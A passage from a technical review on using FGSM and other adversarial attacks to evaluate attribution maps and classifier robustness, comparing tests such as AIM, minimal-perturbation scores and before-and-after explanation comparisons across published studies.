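SmoothGrad's first place is weak evidence that the test is not completely circular. If the loss were exactly linear, no map could beat the plain gradient, but SmoothGrad beat it in nearly all of the rankings. Its average lead was only 0.018. Averaging gradients over nearby images may describe the whole path from the altered image to the original better than the gradient at one end does.

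Nieradzik and colleagues also used their FGSM test to choose the amount of noise in SmoothGrad. In their example, the lowest of four noise levels scored best on the FGSM test and gave the clearest map, while the highest scored best on deletion and produced a grid-like artifact. The circularity argument also predicts the FGSM result, because SmoothGrad with little noise is almost the plain gradient, so the result does not by itself show that the test works.

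A network would provide an independent check if the basis for its predictions were known in advance. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) proposes planting a backdoor in a network and testing whether the map finds its trigger. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* notes that the network may learn only part of the trigger, so even then the correct explanation is not completely certain.

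### Adversarial Information Masking

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) later reached almost the opposite conclusion about gradient maps in *AIM*. Their test, Adversarial Information Masking, builds on the FGSM test but starts from the original image and copies adversarial values into it.

1. PGD takes 10 steps to produce an adversarial version of each input. The perturbation limit is large enough that using the adversarial version of every input reduces the network's accuracy to about the level of guessing.
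2. The program copies the adversarial values into the features that the map ranks highest, starting with a small share and going up to half of them, and measures accuracy at each stage.
3. It repeats this with the features that the map ranks lowest.
4. The main score is the average gap between the two accuracy curves, divided by the accuracy lost when every feature is adversarial. If the map is faithful, altering the features it ranks highest does much more harm than altering those it ranks lowest.

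Hsieh, Fang and Wei compared AIM with setting features to zero and with an extended version of ROAD's interpolation. They used photographs, brain scans, sound recordings, and EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

They first checked each test with random maps, for which the gap should be zero. On images, the average gap was 0.000 for AIM, −0.001 for zeroing and 0.022 for interpolation. AIM's advantage over zeroing was clearer on EEG signals divided into time windows, where the gap was 0.003 for AIM and 0.126 for zeroing. This check is fairly easy to pass, because a random order is as likely as its reverse and the two curves should therefore coincide on average whatever values replace the features.

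The second check was whether the two orders of replacement agree about which attribution methods are best. AIM had the highest rank correlation in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of feature, interpolation in 10 and zeroing in 8. Most of AIM's lead came from sound and EEG. On images it was ahead in 5 of 9 combinations, and in none of the 3 that used ImageNet. Its correlations on ImageNet were between 0.49 and 0.61, compared with 0.76 to 0.82 for interpolation. Zeroing had negative correlations on all three ImageNet networks, so methods that ranked high in one order tended to rank low in the other. These results are strong evidence against zeroing pixels, but they don't establish that adversarial values are better than interpolation on photographs.

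### Why the two tests disagree about gradients

The image results for AIM favor coarse maps. The last column shows the scores from the FGSM test for comparison.

| Map | AIM: harm from altering top-ranked pixels | AIM: accuracy kept when altering bottom-ranked pixels | AIM: gap | FGSM test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.724 | 0.808 | 0.533 | 0.477 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.683 | 0.720 | 0.404 | 0.562 |
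| Integrated Gradients | 0.672 | 0.721 | 0.396 | 0.488 |
| Plain gradient | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.362 | 0.544 |
| Random scores | 0.527 | 0.473 | 0.000 | 0.281 |

SmoothGrad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, ranked highest under AIM, with a gap of 0.538, but had one of the lowest scores in the FGSM test, 0.441. According to a caption in *AIM*, the plain gradient is the least faithful method on images, although the gradient multiplied by the input is slightly lower in the full results, at 0.328.

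The choice of networks probably doesn't explain the reversal. Both studies used ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and RepVGG-B0, and both included ImageNet and the Oxford pets.

The procedures also produce some similar images. After the FGSM test restores the top 60 percent of pixels, the bottom 40 percent are still adversarial. AIM creates the same kind of image when it copies adversarial values into the bottom 40 percent. The second column of the table therefore corresponds closely to part of the FGSM curve. The plain gradient falls furthest behind in this column, which accounts for two-thirds of its deficit against Grad-CAM.

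Four differences remain:

| | FGSM test | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | One signed step | PGD, 10 steps |
| Strength | Always 1/255 | Enough to reduce accuracy to guessing |
| Share of pixels altered | From all to none | Up to half, in both orders |
| Measurement | Probability of the correct class | Accuracy |

The last two can't easily explain the reversal by themselves. If the loss were linear, sorting by gradient size would be the best order at every step, so the plain gradient would do well over any range of steps. Measuring accuracy would make little difference, except on images where the change that raises the loss fastest differs from the one that shrinks the margin fastest.

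Attack strength is a more likely cause. Under AIM, accuracy falls much faster than the number of altered pixels rises. When pixels are altered in random order, the network loses on average 53 percent of the accuracy it can lose while about 28 percent of the pixels are adversarial. So for many images, a fraction of the perturbation is enough to flip the decision, and the full perturbation goes well past the boundary. The gradient at the original image, which need not be normal to the boundary, may be a poor guide that far away.

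PGD also adjusts all the pixels together over 10 steps, so the effect of one pixel can depend on its neighbors. Grad-CAM selects whole regions, which keeps neighboring pixels of the perturbation together. A speckled gradient map selects scattered pixels, which may break up patterns that work only as a unit. Nielsen and colleagues had criticized an earlier test on similar grounds. They argued that attacks are designed to change all pixels and that applying them to only some "breaks the continuity". This objection matters little at 1/255, where the pixels' effects nearly add up, but it is more serious for AIM.

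A direct experiment would run one of the tests at several values of ε and check whether Grad-CAM overtakes the plain gradient as ε grows. Nieradzik and colleagues varied ε, but they reported its effect on the smoothness of the curves, not on the ranking of the maps.

AIM's results for sound also support the first-order account. Large positive and large negative gradients both mark features that an attacker can exploit, so ranking by signed gradient puts vulnerable features at both ends. In the four-pixel example, this ranking puts the pixel with a gradient of −3 last, although restoring that pixel undoes a lot of the damage. On spectrograms, which show the frequencies in a sound over time, the signed gradient had a gap of only 0.003 under AIM, no better than random scores. Taking its absolute value raised the gap to 0.427.

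### The smallest perturbation that flips the decision

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues had earlier proposed a test that measures flip ranking directly. Instead of fixing ε and recording the probability, it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision when the attacker can alter only some of the features. If S is the set of features that the attacker can alter, the score is

ε*(S) = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that x + δ gets a different label and δ is zero outside S

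The test measures how large a perturbation the attacker needs in two cases. If the attacker can alter only the features that the map ranks highest, a small perturbation should be enough. If those features stay fixed and the attacker can alter only the others, the perturbation should need to be large. The program repeats both measurements for different numbers of top features and computes the area under each curve. This gives every image a score without anyone having to choose an ε.

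Finding the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks, so the program uses PGD and sets the perturbation to zero outside S at every step, which gives an upper bound on the minimum. If PGD searches one set of features poorly, perhaps because the gradients there are close to zero, those features will look less important than they are.

The experiments used Euclidean length and 100 random images per dataset. Greedy-AS, a new method, builds a map by repeatedly adding the features that most improve the score.

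| Map | MNIST, altering top features (lower is better) | MNIST, altering the rest (higher is better) | ImageNet, altering top features (lower is better) | ImageNet, altering the rest (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 91.97 | 85.98 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| Leave-one-out | 104.38 | 74.14 | 58.46 | 22.29 |
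| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Random order | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

Greedy-AS came first on every measure, which Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues admit is unsurprising because it was designed to optimize the score. They were more surprised by the plain gradient, which is usually just a baseline but did better on ImageNet than all the other existing methods they tested. They suggest that it benefits from not needing a reference value such as black.

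The circularity argument is another explanation. If the margin m is a linear function of the image and g is its gradient, the smallest Euclidean perturbation within S has length m / ‖g_S‖, where g_S contains only the entries of g for the features in S. Suppose the margin is 10 and the gradient entries are 4, −3, 2 and −1. An attacker who can alter only the first two features needs a perturbation of length 10/5 = 2, while one who can alter only the last two needs a length of 10/√5, or about 4.5. Sorting the features by gradient size again gives the best order. But this test moves the image to the boundary, where the network may no longer be linear, and Greedy-AS found better sets of features than sorting by gradient did.

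Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues also computed insertion and deletion scores, using random replacement values, to see whether Greedy-AS was good only at its own test. On ImageNet, Greedy-AS had the best insertion score, and only SHAP had a better deletion score. They suspect that SHAP's lead came from noisy pixels that are easy to exploit but have no visible meaning. Any map that does well in an adversarial test could do so for the same reason.

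For MNIST digits, Greedy-AS highlights black pixels as well as white ones. Some of the black pixels around a 7 matter because turning them white would make it look like a 9, but they don't show up in a map that multiplies the gradient by the input. The test can also be restricted to perturbations that lead to one chosen class. For one image of a 7, the features that kept the network from predicting a 9 were at the upper left, where a stroke would close the loop, and those that kept it from predicting a 2 were at the lower right, where a 2 has its base.

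## Experiments that compare explanations before and after an attack

Researchers can also use FGSM to test explanations by comparing attribution maps computed before and after an attack, without restoring or copying any pixels. The comparison shows whether the map changes when the network's decision changes, but the result is hard to interpret. A successful attack changes the network's answer while the image looks the same to a person, and researchers disagree about whether a good explanation should change too.

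### Should the explanation stay or change?

In much of the work on "attributional robustness", researchers expect an explanation to stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) give a medical example in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. If a network classified two almost identical tissue images as malignant, a doctor would be alarmed to see the explanations highlight different regions.

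In that example, the network gives the same answer both times. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) that we should expect matching explanations only if the network's outputs also match. In one of their tests, a network misclassified about half of the images altered with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85 percent of those altered with noise of up to 0.06. Researchers who considered only how similar the images look would blame the attribution method for changes in the network's behavior.

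They count an altered image x̃ as similar to x if it meets two conditions:

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ and |S(x̃) − S(x)| ≤ δ

Here S is the score of the class predicted for x, and ρ and δ are fixed limits. A small generator network, trained separately for each image, produces similar images with the same predicted class. The measure is the average Euclidean distance between the original map and the maps for these new images. On each dataset, it ranked the attribution methods in the same order for an accurate network and a poorly trained one (83.9 and 56.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10). An older measure, based on nearby training images, ranked them differently for the two networks. However, a map that never changed would get a perfect score on the new measure. SmoothGrad ranked second for stability and last on a separate test of faithfulness, so the two properties can conflict.

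Manna and Sett take the other side, for cases where the decision flips. They argue that if two similar texts get different labels, the network's reasoning must differ, and a faithful explanation should show it. Their measure, adversarial sensitivity, is the distance

d = (1 − τ) / 2

where τ is the rank correlation between the words' importance scores before and after the attack. A distance of 0 means the same order, 0.5 means unrelated orders and 1 means a complete reversal. These are their results for the language model BERT under an attack that replaces words with similar ones:

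| Explanation method | Film reviews (two classes) | News articles (more than two classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Manna and Sett consider a large distance necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient, because a random ranking would have an average distance of 0.5, well above the plain gradient's. But it isn't necessary either, because a linear classifier's gradient map is correct on both sides of the decision boundary and doesn't change when the decision flips.

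The sign of the scores may account for much of the difference between methods. With two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other. If a method scores how strongly each word supports the predicted class, its ranking therefore reverses whenever the decision flips, even if the network weighs every word as before. Distances above 0.5 indicate a partial reversal. With more than two classes, evidence for the new class is not simply the reverse of evidence for the old one. The distances were indeed lower on the news articles for every method except the plain gradient.

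The two positions are compatible, because Kiourti and colleagues consider pairs of inputs with similar outputs, and Manna and Sett consider pairs with different labels. An FGSM experiment usually produces both kinds of pairs, since some attacks fail. Researchers therefore need to report the two groups separately. They also need to state which class each map explains, because the map for the original class and the map for the newly predicted class explain different outputs.

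### Overlap with the object

Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, compared maps with the outline of the object in the image. They selected 189 ImageNet photographs, each showing a single object, and created a mask for each with the Segment Anything Model, a program that outlines objects. They attacked the classifier EfficientNetV2B0 with FGSM and with the Basic Iterative Method, which repeats the FGSM step, here 10 times. Epsilon was 2.5 percent, or about 6 on the 0-to-255 scale if the percentage refers to the pixel range.

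For each map, the researchers kept the 15 percent of pixels with the highest scores and measured the overlap between these pixels and the mask (shared area divided by combined area).

| Measure | No attack | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy | 89.94% | 58.73% | 45.50% |
| Overlap, Grad-CAM | 34.66% | 33.67% | 32.75% |
| Overlap, LIME | 24.78% | 24.57% | 24.63% |
| Overlap, SmoothGrad | 19.83% | 19.63% | 19.46% |

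FGSM lowered accuracy by 31 points, while no overlap fell by more than one point. A second measure, the average pixel difference between map and mask, changed by at most 1.1 points under either attack. Nur and Sadat conclude that these measures, combined with these attribution methods, do not reveal an attack's influence.

The result doesn't show that the maps stayed the same. Suppose the object covers 30 cells of an image and a map highlights 15. Before the attack, 12 of the highlighted cells are on the object, so the overlap is 12/33, or 36 percent. After the attack, the map highlights 15 other cells, and 12 of these are also on the object. The overlap is still 36 percent, although the two maps share no cells.

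A stable overlap would be correct if the maps really had stayed the same. The attack doesn't move the object, and a network that mistakes one bird for another may still be relying on the bird. A program that outlined objects without using the network would also have a perfectly stable overlap.

Nur and Sadat explained the network's predictions for the attacked images, so the map made after a successful attack explained the wrong class. But their averages also include images on which the attack failed. Judging by the accuracies, the network classified about 170 of the 189 images correctly before the attack and about 111 after FGSM, a net loss of 59. If the entire drop in Grad-CAM's overlap came from those 59 images, their average overlap fell by about 3.2 points, compared with 1.0 across all the images. That would still be a small change, but the published averages are not enough to tell whether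 it happened.

### Explaining why one class beat another

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, attacked ImageNet photographs with FGSM, the Basic Iterative Method and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses optimization to find a small perturbation. For each original and attacked image, they made saliency maps to explain the class that the VGG16 network predicted. The maps from every existing method they tested looked the same before and after the attack. They acknowledge that this could count as an advantage, since the maps still find the object, but argue that different decisions should have different explanations.

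They attribute the similarity to the fact that most methods explain the score of a single class, while the decision depends on the difference between scores. Suppose the head and the background of an image contribute to two class scores as follows:

| | Head | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Panda" before the attack | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| "Gibbon" before the attack | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| "Panda" after the attack | 4.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
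| "Gibbon" after the attack | 4.3 | 1.6 | 5.9 |

The attack changes the network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". A map of the winning class's score highlights the head both before the attack (5.0) and after it (4.3). A map of the winning class's lead over the other class shifts from the head, which puts "panda" ahead before the attack, to the background, which puts "gibbon" ahead afterward.

Gu and Tresp built a map of the second kind from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network's ReLU units. They computed one map for each of two classes, rescaled both, subtracted one from the other and kept the positive part. In one photograph, the map highlighted a vulture's head when an attack failed, and its wings when an attack succeeded and the network predicted "kite".

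This movement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the two classes trade places, the subtraction changes from A − B to B − A, and the positive parts of these two differences never share a pixel. The map would therefore change completely even if the two underlying maps stayed the same.

A further test by Gu and Tresp provides better evidence. They altered the pixels that each map ranked highest in images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and accuracy recovered more with their own map than with the others. This test resembles the restoration tests in the previous section, but it did not use FGSM images. The claim that the other maps looked the same rests on visual inspection alone.

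### Rewarding maps that stay in place

Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model*, treat stability under FGSM as a strength. Their attribution method, SIDU, turns each feature map in the network's last convolutional layer into a mask and runs the network on the masked image. A mask gets a high weight if the resulting prediction is close to the one for the full image and different from those for the other masks. The final map is the weighted sum of the masks.

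They attacked a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs with FGSM, using epsilons of 0.007, 0.05 and 0.1. In one experiment, they compared the maps with recordings of where five people looked while recognizing the objects. In another, they compared each method's maps before and after the attack. The table gives rank correlations, with an epsilon of 0.1 for the attacked images. RISE, the attribution method published along with the deletion and insertion scores, covers random parts of an image and records how the prediction changes.

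| Map | Correlation with human gaze, no attack | Correlation with human gaze, after FGSM | Correlation between the maps before and after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIDU | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| RISE | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

SIDU also did best on two other measures of similarity, and Muddamsetty and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the three methods. Their own example shows the problem with this reasoning. The network correctly labeled an unaltered photograph a flamingo, but labeled it an American egret with an epsilon of 0.007 and a nematode, a kind of worm, with 0.05 and 0.1. SIDU's maps tended to stay on the original object, but a map of the whole flamingo may not be the right explanation for the label "nematode". The correlations combine pairs in which the prediction changed with pairs in which it didn't, and Muddamsetty and colleagues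 don't report how many of the 100 predictions changed.

The results for RISE confirm that comparing maps with a fixed target can hide a change in the maps. RISE's maps agreed with human gaze to almost the same degree before and after the attack, yet the correlation between the maps from before and after was only 0.24. Some of this difference may come from RISE's random masks, because even two runs on the same image would not match exactly. Running RISE twice on each unaltered image would have shown how much of the difference was due to the masks.

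### Changing the explanation without changing the decision

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the explanation rather than the prediction, searching for a perturbation that changes the attribution map as much as possible while the predicted class stays the same. Because the decision doesn't change, this avoids the question of whether the explanation should change with it.

Their attack takes up to 300 signed gradient steps, like PGD, but uses the gradient of a measure of how much the map has changed. One version lowers the scores of the most important pixels, another moves the map's center of mass, and a third shifts importance toward a chosen region. Computing these steps requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the attack replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search. In one example, the network still classified the image as a truck,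 but all three attribution methods they tested highlighted a cloud above it.

The experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and an epsilon of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The control condition randomly added or subtracted 8 at every pixel. Even then, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 with each of the three explanation methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT). The targeted attacks reduced the overlap much further, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

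The overlap measure counts a shift of one pixel as a complete miss. Random noise changed small patches of the maps but mostly preserved their overall shape. Still, the control shows that a changed map after FGSM is weak evidence by itself that the new decision caused the change. A researcher also has to show that the change is larger than the change from random noise of the same size.

Curvature explains why the maps move. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the class score. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a score of the form g(w · x), where g is a curved function, and show that the relative change in each feature's importance is

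(w · δ) g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

A signed step makes w · δ as large as possible, so this change can be large in high dimensions. But it scales every feature's importance score by the same factor, so the normalized maps that Ghorbani and colleagues compare would not change. Changing the relative importance of features requires a network with at least two hidden units that respond to different patterns.

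They also used a single signed step to attack a different kind of explanation, influence functions, which identify the training images that most affected a prediction. In a network that distinguished roses from sunflowers, an epsilon of 8 left an average of only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. For one sunflower, the network became even more confident in the correct answer, but the most influential images changed to pink and red roses.

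A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at a single input, so the maps from before and after the attack may both be correct for their own inputs. The attack changes that sensitivity without changing the network's answer. Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude from the changed map that the attribution methods are broken.

Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, compared explanations under attacks that changed the network's decision and attacks that failed to change it. They made the explanation maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a network's output backward through its layers to give each pixel a share. They attacked 500 test images per dataset with FGSM and PGD and measured how many of the most important pixels stayed the same after the attack.

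In ordinary networks trained on MNIST, the maps changed about as much when the attack hardly moved the class probabilities as when it succeeded, so a change in the map is little evidence that the decision flipped. Bayesian networks, which average the predictions of many networks with different plausible weights, had more stable maps, and these maps changed more when the attack affected the prediction more. On CIFAR-10, the maps of Bayesian networks were only modestly more stable.

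### Cybersecurity classifiers

A study from July 2026 applies the before-and-after design to data other than images. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested classifiers that detect phishing websites and network intrusions, where analysts use SHAP explanations to decide which alerts to investigate. They attacked a small neural network with FGSM and PGD. They also tested two types of model made of many decision trees, Random Forest and XGBoost. These have no useful gradients, so the attacks on them used only the models' outputs:

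- ZOO estimates a gradient by changing one feature at a time.
- Square Attack is the random search that AutoAttack also includes.
- HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels.

The features were standardized, and epsilon ran from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The robustness index is the average accuracy over this range. The explainability stability index is

1 − (average of D(ε) over the range) / D(0.3)

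where D(ε) is the average change in the SHAP scores at a given epsilon.

| Dataset | XGBoost accuracy, no attack | XGBoost robustness, ZOO | XGBoost robustness, Square Attack | XGBoost stability | Random Forest stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.287 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 | 0.142 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 | 0.214 |
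| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.140 |

ZOO barely affected XGBoost's accuracy on three of the four datasets, but Square Attack showed that the model was not robust. A decision tree's output is constant between its split points, so the tiny input changes ZOO uses to estimate gradients usually have no effect, and the estimates are close to zero. The ZOO perturbations still changed XGBoost's explanations. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that an attack too weak to fool a classifier can still mislead an analyst.

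The word "mislead" may be too strong, because the new explanation may accurately describe a changed calculation. The SHAP scores used for trees in this experiment depend only on which side of each split the input falls. If the scores changed, the perturbation must have moved the input across some splits, so the model's calculation changed even though its answer did not.

The stability index is also easy to misread, because it divides by the change at the largest epsilon. If the SHAP scores change in proportion to epsilon, the index is 0.5 regardless of the size of the total change. XGBoost's index of 0.111 on the phishing data means that the average change over the range was 89 percent of the final change. It does not mean that XGBoost's explanations changed more than Random Forest's, and Rajhans and Khawarev warn against reading the index as a measure of size. On NF-ToN-IoT, the difference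 between the two models was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

They report no stability index for the neural network, the only model they attacked with FGSM. Its SHAP scores changed more as epsilon grew, mostly for the features with the largest gradients. FGSM also appeared stronger than PGD on the phishing data, where robustness was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD. An iterative attack should be at least as strong as FGSM, but PGD's steps were too small. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest epsilon. On UNSW-NB15, PGD with steps of 0.05 or more was stronger than FGSM.

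### Attacks confined to a known region

A test is easier to interpret if the researcher knows which part of the image caused the error. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) divided 112 of their own photographs into regions by color and attacked one region at a time. They used a targeted version of the Basic Iterative Method that changes pixels only inside the chosen region and continues until Inception v3 labels the image a wolf spider. This produced 608 adversarial examples. Up to 10 came from the same photograph, so an explanation could not succeed just by finding the photograph's most prominent object.

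They then explained the "wolf spider" prediction with LIME, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. For LIME, they took the top 1 to 20 patches. For the other two methods, they took as many pixels as LIME's patches contained. They ranked the three methods from 1 (best) to 3 by how well the selected pixels matched the attacked region.

| Method | Average rank by overlap | Average rank by share of pixels classified correctly |
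|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| Plain gradient | 2.58 | 2.59 |

The plain gradient came last although the attack followed gradients, so this test does not have the built-in bias of the restoration test. But it has a different bias, because the attacked regions were connected patches of similar color. LIME also selects connected patches of similar pixels, while gradient maps scatter their highest scores over the image. We also can't tell from average ranks how often any method found the region. Göpfert and colleagues say that all three did clearly better than random selection, but that is a low standard.

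In *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) tried to make the comparison fairer. They divided each image into segments and gave every method one score per segment. For the gradient methods, this was the average of the absolute pixel scores. They also introduced a stronger baseline that ignores the network and ranks segments by the size of the perturbation in them. The study extends *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* by Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021).

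Their first test starts with an attack on the whole input.

1. An attack changes the network's prediction to another class.
2. The attribution method explains the new prediction and selects the most important segments.
3. The program copies the perturbation in those segments, and only those, into the original input.
4. If the network's prediction changes, the method has found a part of the attack that works by itself.

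For images, they used targeted PGD on five networks. Epsilon was 0.05 for every network except AlexNet, which needed 0.10. This table gives the share of images whose label changed when they copied three of about 11 segments:

| Network | LIME | Guided backpropagation | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5% | 60.2% | 57.8% | 52.2% |
| VGG16 | 55.4% | 49.4% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
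| ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 36.2% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8% | 19.4% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| Inception v3 | 40.9% | 27.9% | 26.5% | 28.1% |

LIME's lead depends on using segments that follow the colors in the image. When Hoedt and colleagues used a grid of 16 equal squares instead, LIME's rate on ResNet-50 fell to 17.5 percent, about the same as guided backpropagation's 17.6 percent.

The rates are also hard to judge without knowing the best possible result. Some perturbations may need more than three segments to work, in which case no explanation could succeed. With 11 segments there are only 165 ways to choose three, so a program could test them all and find the maximum.

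The audio experiments used a network that detects singing in short excerpts of music. The attack, modeled on Carlini and Wagner's, penalized the squared size of the perturbation to keep it hard to hear. Copying the three segments that LIME ranked highest, out of 20, changed the prediction from "singing" to "no singing" in 32 percent of cases and from "no singing" to "singing" in 41 percent. The baseline did better for almost every number of segments. For images, however, every method did at least about as well as the baseline.

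The attacks may explain this difference. The audio attack penalizes the size of the perturbation, so it makes large changes only where they help, and the size of a change indicates its effect well. PGD with a max-norm limit does not penalize changes within the limit, so it can also change pixels that have little effect. With FGSM the baseline would be almost useless, because nearly every pixel changes by the same epsilon and the ranking would mostly reflect the size of each segment.

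In their second test, Hoedt and colleagues kept the perturbation only in the one, three or five segments where it was largest, and selected the cases in which this was enough to change the prediction. They therefore knew which segments were responsible, and used each attribution method to pick out the same number. When one segment was altered, LIME found it in fewer than half of the audio excerpts, and every method tested on Inception v3 missed it in most of the images. When three or five were altered, the image methods usually found between one and three of them and very rarely all.

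### Effects outside the attacked region

An explanation that misses the attacked region in these tests may still be correct, because the network bases its prediction on the whole image. Göpfert and colleagues point out that pixels outside that region can contribute to both the old label and the new one.

Suppose a photograph has a score of 8 for "flower" and 7 for "wolf spider", and an attack on one petal raises the "wolf spider" score to 9. The attack added only 2 of those 9 points. A map that assigns most of the score to the rest of the image may therefore correctly show where the score comes from, but the test measures whether the map shows what changed the decision.

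The choice of baseline can even guarantee that the map highlights the attacked region. If Integrated Gradients used the original image as its baseline, every pixel outside that region would get a score of zero, whatever the network had learned.

Interactions between features are a harder problem. For example, a score might equal u × v, where u is a value in the attacked region and v is a value outside it. The attack raises u from 0.1 to 1, and v stays at 1. The gradient with respect to v equals u, so it rises from 0.1 to 1, while the gradient with respect to u equals v and doesn't change. The gradient map therefore changes only at v, which the attack did not alter. The map is correct for this score, but the test would count it as a miss.

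Similar interactions can occur in deep networks. Later layers combine signals from large parts of the image, so an altered patch can change how the network responds to the unaltered pixels around it. Neither Göpfert and colleagues nor Hoedt and colleagues report how much the hidden features changed outside the attacked region, so their results don't show whether an explanation failed to identify the altered patch or reflected the patch's effects in the network.

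## How FGSM is used in published evaluations

Most papers that report an FGSM result study something else and use FGSM to test a medical classifier or an object detector, or as the baseline for a new attack. The reader then has to judge whether a test that takes a single signed gradient step supports the paper's conclusion.

### How often studies rely on FGSM

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* calls FGSM the most widely used adversarial test in the literature but gives no count. Checking this would require counting how many studies in a defined sample use FGSM alone, FGSM with PGD, or a standard suite such as AutoAttack. No such count has been found, so individual cases can only serve as examples of how evaluations use FGSM.

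*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest figures to a count of FGSM's use, but it puts all adversarial attacks in one category, so FGSM's share is unknown. The review screened 6,920 records, kept 274, and extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and kind of robustness. Adversarial attacks appeared only with deep learning, in 15 percent of the 269 deep learning combinations. That is about 40 cases, or 8 percent of all combinations, compared with 27 percent for ordinary disturbances such as noise and blur.

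Narrative reviews give a rough idea of how FGSM is used. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (2024) cites a survey that found FGSM, PGD and iterative FGSM were often used on medical images. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (2022) describes five studies that applied existing attacks to medical classifiers. Two used only FGSM, one used FGSM and an attack that changes a single pixel, one used FGSM and PGD, and one used four gradient attacks. These five studies are not a systematic sample. Several reported large losses of accuracy, which FGSM alone is enough to show.

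Other studies use more attacks. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022) used six, including AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images per network, citing the guide by Carlini and colleagues. Even *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a deliberately small study meant to be accessible to students, included PGD to avoid relying on FGSM alone.

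### FGSM and PGD across 326 classifiers

Adding PGD does not always fix the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* scored 326 ImageNet networks by taking the geometric mean of their accuracies under FGSM and PGD and dividing it by their accuracy on unaltered images. It then repeated the comparison with AutoAttack. Two training methods show how much the choice of attack matters. One is A1, a recipe for long training (600 epochs) without adversarial examples.

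| Networks | FGSM and PGD combined | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A1 training of the same 19 designs | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial training of the same 11 designs | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The A1 networks have almost no robustness under AutoAttack, although A1 training looks almost as good as adversarial training on the combined measure. PGD must have missed many adversarial examples too, because a network with a geometric mean of 0.47 keeps at least 22 percent of its accuracy under PGD, even if FGSM does not reduce it.

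The adversarially trained networks did better under AutoAttack than under the weaker attacks. That should not happen with the same perturbation limit, so the two tests probably used different settings, and only scores in the same column can safely be compared. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that almost none of its conclusions would differ under AutoAttack. This is fair for which group is more robust, but not for the size of the difference. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.64.

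### AI agents that audit clinical models

In the clinical-auditing benchmark from July 2026, Eniolade tested whether language models can carry out a security audit by themselves. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions, and had to program four tests and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100. The FGSM test has the largest weight, 35 percent. The other three cover privacy, the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, and the distance to the decision boundary.

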